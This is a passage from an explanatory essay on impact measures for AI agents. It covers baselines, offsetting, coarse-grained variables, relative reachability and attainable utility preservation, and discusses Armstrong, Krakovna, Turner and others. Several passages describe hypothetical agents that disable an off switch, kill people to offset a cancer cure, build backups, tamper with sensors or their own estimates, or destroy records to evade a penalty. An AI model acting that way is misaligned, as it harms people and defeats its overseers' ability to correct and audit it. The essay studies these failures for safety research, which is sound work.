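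In the sushi world, an agent with this score and no baseline took the dish in every episode. When the researchers compared it with an imaginary agent that had done nothing since the start, the real agent never took the dish. Calculating the score exactly is impractical in larger worlds, so they also tried estimating it with a small neural network. With these estimates, the agent interfered 0.64 times per episode without the baseline and 0.05 times with it.

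Krakovna and colleagues proved that the version of their method with a baseline never creates an incentive to interfere, but only for worlds without chance. Suppose a visitor enters a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop a visitor who is about to knock over the vase, and it shouldn't break the vase itself when the visitor would have left it intact. An average over both possibilities can't separate these cases, so the agent would have to know whether this particular visitor was going to knock over the vase. A simulator can supply this by replaying the same random numbers, but they say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator.

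### When an agent should undo its own effects

The usual example of dangerous offsetting is an AI that cures cancer. Because of the cure, fewer people die next year than if the AI had done nothing, and an impact measure that includes the death rate counts the drop as a deviation. A capable AI could collect its reward for the cure and then kill enough people to bring the death rate back to the baseline. The robot that puts the vase back on the belt does the same thing on a small scale.

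But a robot that closes the door behind it is also cancelling one of its own effects, and in this case people would want it to. Krakovna and colleagues distinguish the two cases by asking whether the effect is part of the task. The robot's task was to save the vase on the belt, so it shouldn't undo that. Opening the door was only a means of getting to the shop, so the robot should close it again.

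*Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Krakovna, posting as Vika, 2020) gives a more dangerous version of the door example. A self-driving car has to accelerate to reach its destination, and then keeps rolling unless it brakes. Ahead of it, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. With stepwise inaction, the car incurs the penalty for the predicted collision when it accelerates. Once it is moving, hitting the pedestrian is the default outcome, so the car has no incentive to brake. With inaction from the start, the baseline is a parked car and an unharmed pedestrian, so the car stops at the light.

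Krakovna and colleagues had noticed a related fault in 2018. On a winding road, a driver who does nothing will soon crash. Spilling coffee over the seats makes no difference compared with a crash, so a car with the stepwise baseline could spill it without penalty. Following the road would be a better default for driving, but it is hard to define a default that suits every task.

One remedy is to keep inaction from the start as the baseline and change how the designer rewards the task. Suppose the robot takes the vase off the belt with 17 steps left, and loses 1 point for each step the vase is whole because under inaction it would have broken. With a single reward of 50 points for the rescue, the robot earns 50 − 17 = 33 if it then leaves the vase alone, but 48 if it puts the vase back after two steps. If the designer instead gives 3 points for each step the vase spends off the belt, the robot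 earns 17 × (3 − 1) = 34 by leaving it there and only 4 by putting it back after two steps. The robot now has a reason to leave the vase alone, and the reward doesn't stop it from closing doors.

Krakovna and colleagues think it reasonable to rely on the task reward in this way, because a designer can't list every side effect but should be able to say what finishing the job looks like. This works for the vase but is less convincing for the cancer cure. Rewarding the AI for every day that its patients stay healthy would stop it from making them ill again, but it could still balance the death rate by killing other people. Only a measure that counted those deaths as a change in their own right would penalize this.

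Another suggestion in Vika's post, for tasks that give rewards only occasionally, is to reset the baseline to the current state each time the agent receives a reward. Once the robot has received its reward for the vase, the baseline includes a vase off the belt, so putting it back would be a new deviation. This gives the wanted result in all three columns of the table. But any harm still on its way when the agent receives the reward becomes part of the new baseline. If the wind started only after the robot had reached the shop, the robot would have no reason to go home and close the door. For an agent that receives a reward at every step, this baseline is the same as stepwise inaction.

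### Holding the world still

An agent whose baseline is the world's starting state incurs a penalty whenever anyone eats, builds, moves house or dies. A powerful agent could reduce its penalty by interfering to prevent all of these.

Using inaction as the baseline removes the agent's incentive to keep the world still, but can leave a subtler incentive to keep the world on the course it would have taken without the agent. If the programmers change their plans because of something the agent did, the agent could reduce its penalty by altering the programmers so that they act as they would have otherwise. In the extreme case, it would spread across space to keep everything else on that course.

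An agent may also prepare the world so that its later actions disturb less. Suppose it expects to do 100 jobs, each of which disturbs the weather and incurs a penalty of 2. Suppose also that building a weather-control system incurs a single penalty of 50. Building one during the first job reduces the agent's total penalty by up to 148, because the other 99 jobs no longer affect the weather, though the first still does. With stepwise inaction, the baseline for every later action includes the system. If the baseline were instead a world in which the AI was never switched on, the system would count as a deviation for as long as the weather differed from what it would have been.

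This incentive arises only if the agent adds up its penalties across many jobs and R counts its chaotic effects on the weather. If R counts only foreseeable effects, the ordinary jobs incur almost no penalty, while a machine that controls the weather incurs an enormous one. The incentive then mostly disappears for weather, but it could remain for things the agent can predict, such as how its programmers will react.

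### Two AIs that excuse each other

Comparing an agent with its own inaction can also fail when something else would have done the same job. Suppose two AIs have to paint 1,000 cars and normally share the work equally, but if either stops, the other paints all 1,000. Each AI calculates that every car would be painted even if it took the null action, so it concludes that it has changed almost nothing. Both have an R close to zero, although no cars would be painted without the two of them. R would be just as low if their job were to seize every nearby factory.

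A single AI could bring this about by building its own backup. Adding a second AI during the first job might not count as extra impact, because the two together take the same steps that one would have taken alone. From the next job onwards, each AI's actions add little measured impact, because the other would take them anyway. A designer could require the first AI to count how the backup will affect later penalties, but the AI would then be planning its impact across several jobs, which was one of the conditions for building the weather-control system.

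People can act as the backup too. Armstrong and Levinstein point out that if the noisy wire blocked the signal, the designers would probably try again. The world given not-X would then contain the same AI, switched on a little later, so the AI might conclude that its only impact is to make everything happen slightly sooner. They suggest preventing the AI from taking such repeat attempts into account.

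They similarly propose making each AI in a group indifferent to whether the others exist, for cases where the AIs are individually low-impact but their joint effect is large. In the car example, each AI would calculate its impact as if it were the only one, and would find that it was responsible for the painting. They describe this as a patch for one problem, with no guarantee that there aren't others. Elsewhere, they discuss two robots that each act as if the other is off. If the robots can move around and see each other working, each has to find some explanation for what it sees, and its behaviour becomes undefined.

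### Does a penalty make an agent seek power?

In the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Yudkowsky expected an AI with a huge penalty to use great power to reduce it, while Christiano expected it to do nothing. Each prediction holds under different assumptions. Let the task value u lie between 0 and 1, and suppose first that the null action achieves nothing and has no penalty:

Null action: U = 0 − 0 = 0

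Any other plan: U = u − μR ≤ 1 − μR

A plan to take over the world in order to tidy up the agent's effects can therefore beat the null action only if its penalty μR is below 1. Another commenter asked more simply why the AI wouldn't just turn itself off, since making the universe proceed as if it had never existed would take massive resources, and using them would itself be a huge change.

Now suppose the null action also has a penalty, N. Another plan beats it if u − μR > −N, or equivalently, if μR < N + u. The agent will therefore accept a penalty of almost N + 1. If N is 40, doing nothing scores −40, and a takeover with a penalty of 10 scores at least −10, even if it doesn't help with the task.

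Yudkowsky's argument works only if doing nothing has a large penalty and seizing power reduces that penalty by more than the seizure itself adds. Christiano's argument works only if the task value is limited, doing nothing has a penalty close to zero, and the measure reliably gives a takeover a penalty above 1. For the agent to be useful as well as safe, some modest plan must also score above zero. Christiano thought these conditions were fairly easy to meet for the boxed AI he had in mind, whose effects are counted for only an hour.

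Whether Yudkowsky or Christiano is right depends partly on the baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, N grows as the world changes, and only an agent with power over the world can stop it from growing, so Yudkowsky's worry seems justified. If it is stepwise inaction, doing nothing has no penalty by definition, so Christiano's condition on the null action always holds, but the agent leaves the door open. If it is a world in which the agent was never turned on, N is small only if people can't tell that the agent is running, and they may learn something even from an oracle's silence.

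If the baseline is inaction from the start, N is zero only until the agent acts. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an oracle answers "yes" to a question, the answer makes the reader sneeze, and the sneeze prevents a hurricane that would have destroyed Florida. When the oracle realises this, it breaks out of its box and destroys Florida in the way that most resembles a hurricane. It can no longer avoid the penalty by doing nothing, because Florida is still standing and in the baseline it is not.

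The example needs an oracle that can't foresee the hurricane when it answers but can work out later that its answer prevented one. If it had foreseen the effect, it could have given the empty output. If it never found out, it would have nothing to offset. Christiano's exclusive-or argument covers the sneeze, but an agent could easily learn about other effects after it has acted, such as a broken friendship or a market crash. For those, the limit of 1 on the task value doesn't stop it from taking drastic action to undo them.

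No experiment has tested the dispute directly. The closest result comes from another of the worlds that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018, in which an agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. The agent disabled the switch under three of the eight versions of the penalty when the baseline was inaction from the start, and under none when it was the starting state. All three penalised the agent only for losing options compared with doing nothing, and an agent that keeps itself running loses none. In these cases the penalty failed to restrain the agent, whereas Yudkowsky feared that the penalty itself would drive an agent to seek power. The agent left the switch alone under the versions that penalised gains as well as losses, but Krakovna and colleagues warn that such penalties can also make it harder for an agent to bring about changes that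 people want.

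## Significance as change in measured variables

An impact measure also needs a rule for deciding which differences from the baseline count. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world given X, where the AI is on, with the world given not-X, where it stays off. Comparing the probabilities of complete worlds wouldn't work, because a complete description of a world includes whether the AI is running. Every world therefore has a probability of zero under one of the two conditions, and the two sets of possible worlds would have no members in common even if the AI gave an empty output.

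### Twenty billion questions

Their first solution is coarse graining, which they also call "twenty billion questions". The designer lists a huge number of variables and treats two worlds as the same if they agree on all of them. The examples include the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V stands for one complete set of readings, the impact measure is

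R = the maximum, over all V, of |P(V | X) − P(V | not-X)|

The AI estimates the probability of each set of readings with itself on and with itself off, and R is the largest difference between the two estimates for any set.

Suppose the list has only two variables: whether the amount of iron in the upper atmosphere is normal or high, and whether the stock market rises or falls this week. If the AI is off, the iron will certainly be normal and the market is equally likely to rise or fall. The AI considers a plan that would certainly make the iron high and wouldn't affect the market. There are four possible sets of readings. The plan lowers the probability of two of them from 0.5 to 0 and raises the other two from 0 to 0.5, so R is 0.5.

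In the discussion under *The mathematics of reduced impact*, Armstrong explained why he grouped worlds by all the variables together instead of averaging the change in each one. In an average over a million variables, a drastic change in the iron would almost disappear. He compared this to a guard who reports that every camera shows no intruder, except camera 5, which is broken. He also wanted the penalty to depend on the largest deviation at any moment, because otherwise an AI could take over the world and restore the readings afterwards.

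The list is meant to be broad enough that an AI can't gain much power without changing some variable on it. Armstrong and Levinstein think this may take billions of variables. The number of groups grows so fast that 270 yes-or-no variables define more groups than there are atoms in the observable universe. They expect each new variable to make the constraints harder to evade, because the AI has to satisfy all of them at once.

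The AI only estimates these variables, so nobody has to measure them. Their definitions can also be rough. For example, we could define the closing numbers on the Shanghai stock exchange as the signal on a particular wire. In a world without the exchange, that wire might carry noise or nothing, but worlds could still be grouped by its signal.

### What can go on the list

The list of variables has to exclude the AI's own electricity use, which is zero if the AI is off and, say, 500 watts if it is on. If it were included, every group of worlds would be possible only given X or only given not-X, which is the problem that grouping was supposed to solve.

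The county's total electricity use can stay on the list if the AI's share is tiny compared with the ordinary variation. Suppose the AI's forecast of the county's demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. An extra 500 watts then changes the probability of any range of readings by at most about 0.00002. An AI in a large data centre might use enough power to change the county's total noticeably, and that variable would then have to come off the list too.

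Other variables can be too closely connected to the AI in less obvious ways. Armstrong imagined that the company that built the AI is about to sell shares and will publish the results of the AI's first test just before the sale. The AI might then be able to predict how a useful answer would move the stock market, and it would give the empty output to avoid the penalty. He suggested that the market's volatility might be harder to predict than its level.

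Armstrong therefore wanted variables that chaos makes unpredictable after a small disturbance but that would still change predictably if the AI did something drastic. He called this a tall order, and he worried most that there might not be enough of them to cover every kind of misbehaviour.

### A billion groups

The following example, which is not in Armstrong and Levinstein's paper, shows a flaw in their formula. Suppose that without the AI, the world is equally likely to end up in any of one billion groups. With the AI, it is equally likely to end up in any of a billion other groups, so the AI has ruled out everything that could have happened without it. But each group's probability has only gone from 10⁻⁹ to 0 or from 0 to 10⁻⁹, so R is only 10⁻⁹.

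A list of variables can easily produce this many groups. In the iron example, R was 0.5 because the list included one fifty-fifty variable that the plan didn't affect. Each additional variable like this halves R, even though the plan stays the same. Adding these variables doesn't change the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any one event under two distributions.

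| Independent fifty-fifty variables that the plan doesn't affect | R (largest change in one group) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1 |
| 30 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 |

Lengthening the list makes the measure weaker here, although it was meant to make it stricter. A large part of the problem is that the chaotic variables Armstrong wanted stay uncertain whatever the AI does. In the earlier paperclip example, seizing every factory gained about 0.05 more task value than running one machine. If R were 10⁻⁹ for the takeover, μ would have to be about 50 million to prevent it, even if the single machine had no penalty. The formula still detects an AI that forces the world into one predictable state, because the probability of that state rises to 1. But an AI could avoid detection by letting coin tosses decide thirty of the measured details.

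Total variation distance catches the change because an event can include many groups. "The iron is high" is an event, whatever the other variables do, and its probability rises from 0 to 1. To calculate the distance, the AI adds up the changes in every group and halves the total:

½ × (2 × 10⁹ groups) × 10⁻⁹ = 1

This repair is close to Armstrong's original 2012 proposal, which was to add up the differences over all groups. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the maximum only as an example of a formula that could work, and say that "softer" versions might too. A designer could calculate the total variation distance at each moment and still use the largest value over time, which would keep Armstrong's protection against an AI that tidies up afterwards.

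Another version, from Naiff and Goel's *Low-impact agency* (2023), is the expected size of the largest change in any single variable. Extra variables don't dilute this measure, but it has the chaos problem Armstrong warned about. In the earlier example of the storm and the 100 towns, it would be close to its maximum.

Total variation distance has its own weakness because it can't exceed 1. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula has the same maximum, although they write elsewhere in the paper that R has no upper limit. If the number of pink cars is on the list, an AI that is certain to paint one car pink has already reached a distance of 1, the same as for a takeover. It then has no reason to avoid further damage. The designer could remove pink cars from the list, but would also have to remove everything else that the job predictably changes.

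### How much the AI matters to different goals

Painting one car and taking over the world differ in how much they matter to people. Armstrong and Levinstein's importance measure tries to capture this with a large set of utility functions, each representing a different goal. If the AI has a low impact, learning that it is on should make little difference to what any of these goals can expect:

R = the maximum, over all u′ and S, of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, not-X)|

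Here u′ is one of the utility functions, E(u′) is its expected value, and S is any selection from a large set of facts that could be true whether the AI is on or off.

The facts in S help with one problem of penalising only foreseeable effects. In the earlier lake example, pouring in the untested additive left the agent's estimate of a toxic bloom at 50%, because the agent didn't know whether the additive causes blooms or prevents them. Let u′ be 1 for a clean lake and 0 for a bloom. Without extra facts, the expected value of u′ is 0.5 whether the AI is off or on. But if S is the fact that this additive causes blooms, the expected value is 0.5 with the AI off and 0 with the AI on. R is then at least 0.5, and the agent can't lower it by not testing the additive.

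The same feature can also make chaotic effects count as significant again. In the exclusive-or example, the agent's input barely changed the probability of a storm because the other 99 inputs were uncertain. If the set of facts includes the exact values of those inputs, some S contains all of them, and given that S, the agent's input determines whether the storm happens. Measured by a utility function about storms, moving a few electrons would then have a huge effect. To avoid this, the designer would have to include facts about the additive's chemistry but exclude such detailed facts about the air.

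The utility functions are also hard to choose. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI or another superintelligence could select a set likely to include everything people care about or could care about. The designers would add other functions in case people had overlooked something, and would remove any that depend directly on whether the AI is on. Using a superintelligence for this seems circular, because the designers would have to trust its choice before they had a reliable way to make an AI safe.

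The functions also need a common scale. Multiplying a utility function by 1,000 doesn't change how it ranks outcomes, but it multiplies that function's contribution to R by 1,000, so choosing each function's scale means deciding how much each goal counts. Because R is a maximum, one function that strongly favours keeping cars their original colour could stop the AI from painting them.

Armstrong's 2012 version compared the importance of facts instead. If nobody builds an AI next year, the name of the next US president matters more than whether an intricate combination of lights and sounds could hack a human mind. If an AI tries to take over the world that year, that vulnerability matters more. A low-impact AI should leave facts in the order of importance they would have had without it, so an AI trying to take over would have to rely on facts that were going to be important anyway. Armstrong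 thought this could be a very powerful restriction, but he admitted he had no clear way to measure importance.

### How easily someone could detect the AI

Another proposal, from Armstrong and Levinstein, doesn't need a list of goals. They imagine an inhabitant of nineteenth-century London who left no record. If someone today has a partial description of this person and all the surviving evidence, and still can't tell whether the person existed, the person probably had very little impact.

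For an AI, the judge would be an ideal reasoner that examines a slice of the future, perhaps 50 years after the AI might have been switched on. Because such a reasoner might always find some trace, Armstrong and Levinstein measure how much of the data it needs. It receives a random proportion ρ of all the data, which they write as g^ρ, and R is the smallest ρ for which

E′[P(g^ρ | X) / P(g^ρ | not-X)] > 10

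or for which the same holds with X and not-X swapped. E′ is the AI's own estimate of what the ideal reasoner would find, and they acknowledge that the threshold of 10 is somewhat arbitrary. Both probabilities also take into account background information from before the AI might have been switched on, which the formula here leaves out.

Suppose the future contains a million independent records. If an AI takes over the world, each record might multiply the expected ratio by 2. Four records are enough, since 2⁴ is 16, so R is 0.000004. If a modest AI leaves only faint traces, each record might multiply the ratio by 1.00001. The reasoner needs about 230,000 records, so R is 0.23.

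The more harmful AI has the smaller R, so subtracting μR from the task value would favour the takeover. A designer could fix this by using 1 − R as the penalty instead.

A more serious problem is that an AI can leave evidence of itself without doing harm. Suppose a harmless AI leaves one signed receipt among the million records, and that this receipt is a million times as probable if the AI was on. A sample of nine records has only about a 1 in 111,000 chance of including the receipt, but the ratio is so large when it does that the average reaches about 10. The harmless AI has an R of about 0.000009, almost the same as the takeover. Such a measure would also give an AI a reason to destroy records of its work, which its overseers may need to check what it has done.

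### Comparing only the shape of the future

The last of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals compares general features of the two probability distributions, such as their variance or number of peaks, rather than matching up worlds. Without a powerful AI, the future could go in many directions. A powerful AI pursuing a single goal would probably make the future more predictable, so the distribution with the AI should be more concentrated.

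This measure also fails on the billion groups. There are a billion equally likely outcomes both before and after the AI acts, so the two distributions have exactly the same shape. Armstrong and Levinstein recognise the general danger that an AI might produce a distribution that looks similar but describes a world arranged entirely around its goal.

The standard way to compare two distributions is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q, it is

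D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log₂ [P(w) / Q(w)]

where the sum covers every outcome w. Suppose P is a fair coin. If Q gives heads a probability of 0.9 and tails 0.1, the divergence is about 0.74 bits. If Q gives tails a probability of only 0.001, it rises to about 4 bits. As that probability approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit, because tails still happens half the time under P.

The probability that the AI is off is 0 given X and 1 given not-X, so the divergence is infinite for every plan, whichever distribution comes first, and can't be used to rank plans. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest bounded Bregman divergences, which are always finite, but leave open whether these would work. The simplest one, the sum of the squared differences in probability, is only 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the billion groups, so being finite doesn't make a measure adequate.

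### Tampered sensors and gaps in the list

Most objections in the comments on *The mathematics of reduced impact* concerned coarse graining. Several commenters asked how an AI's estimates could be about iron in the atmosphere rather than the reading of an iron sensor. An AI could tamper with the sensor, or alter itself so that it believed the reading was normal. One commenter thought that a designer who could make an AI care about the iron itself would already have done much of the work needed to make it care about what people want.

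Armstrong agreed that his method would probably fail if the AI had a poor model of the world. But he argued that a designer needs only basic physics to define iron and a notion of position to define the atmosphere, which is much easier than defining love. The definition could be slightly wrong, as long as it referred to something that a misbehaving AI would change.

Armstrong and Levinstein define a variable as the signal on a wire, using the Shanghai stock exchange as an example. This avoids the problem of meaning but makes the problem of tampering worse, because an AI could close the exchange and send plausible numbers down the wire. They reply that the AI would have to do the same for billions of other variables, and that the penalty should stop it before it has the power to do so.

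An AI that can change its own beliefs could lower R without faking any readings, because, as Armstrong and Levinstein point out, it calculates R from its own probability estimates. They argue that an AI committed to low impact would have a reason to keep those estimates accurate, but they don't find this argument fully reassuring. Naiff and Goel think the incentive to distort the estimates is even stronger than the incentive to tamper with a reward signal, because an AI that underestimates its impact is free to pursue its goals in the real world.

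Other commenters doubted that a longer list was safer. Armstrong said he could find a loophole in any wish for immortality but wouldn't know where to begin with a few million constraints on every kind of natural and artificial process. A commenter replied with computer scientist Tony Hoare's remark that a design can be so simple that it obviously has no faults or so complicated that it has no obvious faults. A designer may fail to find a loophole because the list is too complicated to understand.

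The same commenter proposed a thought experiment in which people write the constraints and a much more intelligent person looks for a way around them. He guessed that each attempt would take a few days and have about a 1% chance of success. At three days per attempt, the person would have about a 70% chance of succeeding within a year. Armstrong said he didn't know what would happen, but that the system could be tested on toy problems.

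Armstrong gave two reasons to expect the list to work anyway. When people aim at a simple indicator of success, such as a test score, they can often raise it without improving what it stands for. He thought this happened mainly because the indicator is much simpler than what it measures, so he suggested using more measurements than there are bits in the AI's program. He also argued that an AI with an easy task has little to gain from a takeover, so even a small penalty would deter it. But with the maximum formula, the penalty may be a billion times smaller than intended, and adding measurements can make it even smaller.

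### Learning which changes matter

Someone would still have to decide what belongs on a tamper-proof list. Naiff and Goel describe a case they attribute to Armstrong, in which an AI's actions slightly unbalance the Earth. The AI can predict that this will noticeably shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing every human being would be trivial by comparison if impact were measured by the mass moved. People care far more about the deaths, but that priority can't be derived from physics.

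Christiano thought the agent should learn such judgments from people. In a discussion under Yudkowsky's article *Low impact*, he proposed an agent that avoids any change it predicts a person would call problematic. The agent would need enough information to predict people's answers, but nobody would have to write down every forbidden change.

Christiano argued that this agent should do at least as well as one with a separately learned measure of impact. Suppose the agent can't learn which changes are important but can learn which are big, and that 1% of big changes are important. A competent learner will predict at least as well as one that gives every big change a 1% chance of being important. If a harmful change does 1,000 times as much harm as a typical big change does good, even a 1% chance is enough reason to avoid all big changes. An agent that predicts badly but handles its uncertainty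 properly would therefore be too cautious rather than too bold.

He also had practical reasons. Learning had a better record than working out definitions by hand and would fit more easily into existing AI systems, and he doubted that low impact had a clean mathematical definition.

Yudkowsky objected that people could check only a limited number of warnings. In his example, ten checkers can each do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day, or 440 altogether. If the agent ranks the catastrophic action 1,000th among possible dangers, nobody will reach it that day. Christiano's 1% estimate doesn't help the checkers, because it gives every big change the same priority. They would need 25 days to give 10,000 big changes even a quick check. An agent that avoided all 10,000 would not need the checkers but might get little done.

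Yudkowsky was more worried about plans unlike any in the training examples. An image classifier can work well on ordinary photographs and then confidently mislabel a carefully chosen pattern of static. Similarly, an agent that searches for plans with a low predicted impact might find some whose impact it has wrongly learned to predict as low, especially as it becomes more capable and can consider new kinds of plan. Designers who understood the agent's definition of low impact could be more confident about how it would treat such plans.

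Christiano worried about the same danger, especially when a weak agent with simple plans gives way to a smarter one whose plans might be partly optimised to look low-impact. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought a written definition would cope with this change better than a learned one, and suggested that they might not disagree much about the final agent. Yudkowsky thought they disagreed about how much the programmers need to understand. In his view, relying on safety systems would almost certainly end in disaster if nobody fully understood how they generalised.

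Naiff and Goel mostly favor learning, and argue that impact should be easier to learn than human values as a whole. People who disagree about whether an invasion is good can still agree that it is a major event. When people disagree about impact, the agent can use the highest estimate anyone gives. It can also use rough indicators, such as whether the moon has disappeared. Few people care about the moon for its own sake, but its disappearance would change many things they do care about.

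They also argue that the agent doesn't need to know exactly how large a big impact is, as long as it recognises that the impact is big, and that overestimating is safer than underestimating. But an agent that searches for plans with low estimated impact will tend to find plans whose impact it has underestimated, which is Yudkowsky's objection again. Naiff and Goel suggest training a separate classifier on people's ratings of impact after the agent has learned how the world works, so that later changes in its understanding are less likely to distort the concept of impact. They accept that the agent might still learn to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and call for experiments to measure how often this happens.

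## Significance as lost options

Measures based on a list of variables or a classifier of big changes need people to write the list or rate examples. Relative reachability (2018) and attainable utility preservation (2019) need less human judgment. Both count an effect as significant if it changes what the agent could still bring about. Breaking a vase rules out every future that includes the vase, while moving it to another shelf rules out almost none. A designer can therefore ask the agent to leave most possibilities open without knowing what people will want next year.

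### Relative reachability

Krakovna and colleagues start from reachability, or how easily the agent can get from one state to another. For states x and y, they define it as

R(x; y) = max_π E[γ_r^N]

In this formula, R stands for reachability, not the impact measure. π is a policy, N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y, E is the average over chance, and γ_r is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The maximum picks out the best policy. If γ_r is 0.99, a state five steps away has a reachability of 0.99⁵, or about 0.95, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. If γ_r is 1, distance doesn't matter, and R is the agent's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y.

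The simplest penalty would be 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. But without discounting, this reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so an agent that has broken one vase has no reason to spare ninety-nine others. Relative reachability takes every state into account:

d_RR(s_t; s′_t) = (1/|S|) Σ_s max(R(s′_t; s) − R(s_t; s), 0)

Here s_t is the state after t steps, s′_t is the baseline state at the same step, S is the set of all states and |S| is their number. For each state s, the agent compares how easily it could have reached s from the baseline with how easily it can reach s now. Taking the maximum with 0 discards gains, so d_RR is the average loss of reachability.

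Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a room with two vases, which has four states because each vase is either whole or broken. While both vases are whole, the agent can reach all four states. After it breaks one, it can reach only two. Without discounting, the score is the fraction of states the agent can no longer reach, so breaking one vase scores 2/4, or 0.5. Breaking both leaves one reachable state and scores 0.75.

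Under relative reachability, each broken vase adds less to the score than the one before. In a room with 100 vases, breaking one still halves the number of reachable states and scores 0.5. Breaking ten scores 0.999, so breaking the other ninety adds less than 0.001. Breaking all 100 therefore scores higher than breaking one, but only about twice as high.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary goals. These are reward functions that the agent never pursues and uses only to test whether an action changes what it could achieve. The penalty for taking action a in state s is

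PENALTY(s, a) = Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

The symbol ∅ is the null action. Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect on auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty adds up how much the action changes this figure for each goal, compared with doing nothing for one step. To keep it in proportion, Turner and colleagues divide it by what the agent could achieve on all the auxiliary goals after doing nothing:

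SCALE(s) = Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R(s, a) is now the task reward, and λ is the weight on the penalty, which earlier formulas called μ.

The argument for AUP is based on the assumption that the designer has probably got the task reward slightly wrong and will want to correct it later. The correction is useless if the agent has already destroyed what the corrected task needs. In a factory, breaking an expensive machine makes it harder to produce many kinds of widget, and spilling paint interferes with every goal that involves a clean floor. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue a range of unrelated goals will therefore often preserve its ability to pursue the right goal, even if the right goal isn't among them.

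Unlike relative reachability, AUP penalises gains in an agent's abilities as well as losses. Turner and colleagues penalise gains, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better at the correct task, because people must also be able to correct the agent. Only a penalty on gains discourages an agent from hiding to avoid being switched off.

### A box in a corner

A small example, not taken from either paper, shows how the measures work. A room has two rows of four squares, and a box stands against the top wall on the second square from the left. The robot moves one square at a time and pushes the box by walking into it. It can't pull, and it can't get between the box and the wall, so the box can only slide left or right along the top row. If the box reaches either corner, the robot can never move it again.

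There are 28 states, because the box has four possible squares and the robot can be on any of the other seven. The robot can reach all of them from the starting position. If it pushes the box one square to the right, along the wall, it can still walk around and push the box back, so all 28 states remain reachable and relative reachability without discounting is 0. If it instead pushes the box left into the corner, it can reach only the seven states with the box in that corner. It has lost 21 of the 28 states, so the score is 0.75.

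Suppose AUP has four auxiliary goals, one for each square in the top row. Each goal gives 1 point for every step the box spends on its square, and each later step counts for 1% less than the one before, so keeping the box on its current square forever earns 100 points. The robot has to stand to the right of the box to push it into the corner and to the left to push it along the wall, so the values for waiting differ slightly.

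| Square the box should be on | Wait (robot on the right) | Push into the corner | Wait (robot on the left) | Push along the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (corner) | 98.0 | 99.0 | 94.1 | 93.2 |
| 2 (present square) | 100.0 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 95.1 |
| 3 | 94.1 | 0 | 98.0 | 99.0 |
| 4 (corner) | 93.2 | 0 | 97.0 | 98.0 |

Pushing the box into the corner changes the four values by a total of 287.3 points, which is 0.75 of the 385.3 points available from waiting. Pushing it along the wall changes them by 7.8 points out of 389.1, or 0.02. With λ at 10, the penalty is 7.5 points for the corner push and 0.2 for the wall push, so the robot would slide the box along the wall for even a small reward.

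### Why waste heat scores so little

Waste heat was a problem for earlier measures, and on the face of it, it should be one for reachability too, because once a motor has warmed a room, the exact arrangement of molecules that would otherwise have existed can no longer be reached.

But the robot couldn't have produced any chosen arrangement of molecules in a cool room either. Each arrangement was practically unreachable before and still is, so nothing is lost. The same argument implies that breaking a vase loses nothing, because if a state specifies every atom, no particular state containing a whole vase was ever reachable.

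Krakovna and colleagues offer a version for large worlds that avoids this. It measures how close the agent can get to s, rather than whether it can reach s exactly. A state at distance δ from s gets a credit of e^(−δ), which is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the distance grows. Suppose the distance depends on the condition of the vase and not on individual molecules. If the room gets slightly warmer, the robot can still get about as close to any state as it could before. Once the vase is broken, the robot can't get close to any state in which the vase is whole, so it loses about half of the states it could get close to before. But the designer still has to choose how to measure distance, which is the same decision as choosing variables for coarse graining.

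In AUP, the auxiliary goals determine which effects count as significant. A goal that rewards an intact vase loses nearly all its value when the vase breaks, but hardly any goal depends on a fraction of a degree of temperature. Chaotic effects on the weather mostly drop out too, because each Q_i is an average over the outcomes the agent expects. To this extent AUP measures foreseeable effects, and it has the same weakness as other measures that do, since a more capable agent can foresee more.

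Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, prove a related result about changes that the agent can easily reverse. If the agent can certainly get from one state to another and back, and the longer of the two journeys takes k steps, then for any goal that pays between 0 and 1 point per step, the values of the two states differ by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

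where γ is the discount factor. After pushing the box along the wall, the robot needs nine steps to restore the original position exactly. With γ at 0.99, the limit is about 8.6 points out of a possible 100, whichever goal the designer chooses. There is no way back from the corner, so the result sets no such limit there.

### Tests in small worlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested their measure on a similar problem. A box blocks the way to a goal worth 50 points, and the robot loses 1 point with each move. The shortest path pushes the box down into a corner, while a slightly longer one pushes it to the right. Even the push to the right can't be fully undone, because moving the box back leaves the robot on the other side of it. The simple unreachability measure therefore gave both pushes the maximum penalty, and the robot took the short path whichever baseline the researchers used. With relative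 reachability or attainable utility, it took the longer, safe path nearly every time.

These results come from averages over 20 runs, with eight candidate weights for each penalty. The researchers kept the weight that did best on a hidden score, which recorded whether the robot had behaved safely. This is a fair way to find out whether a penalty can work, but a designer who had such a score outside an experiment wouldn't need an impact measure.

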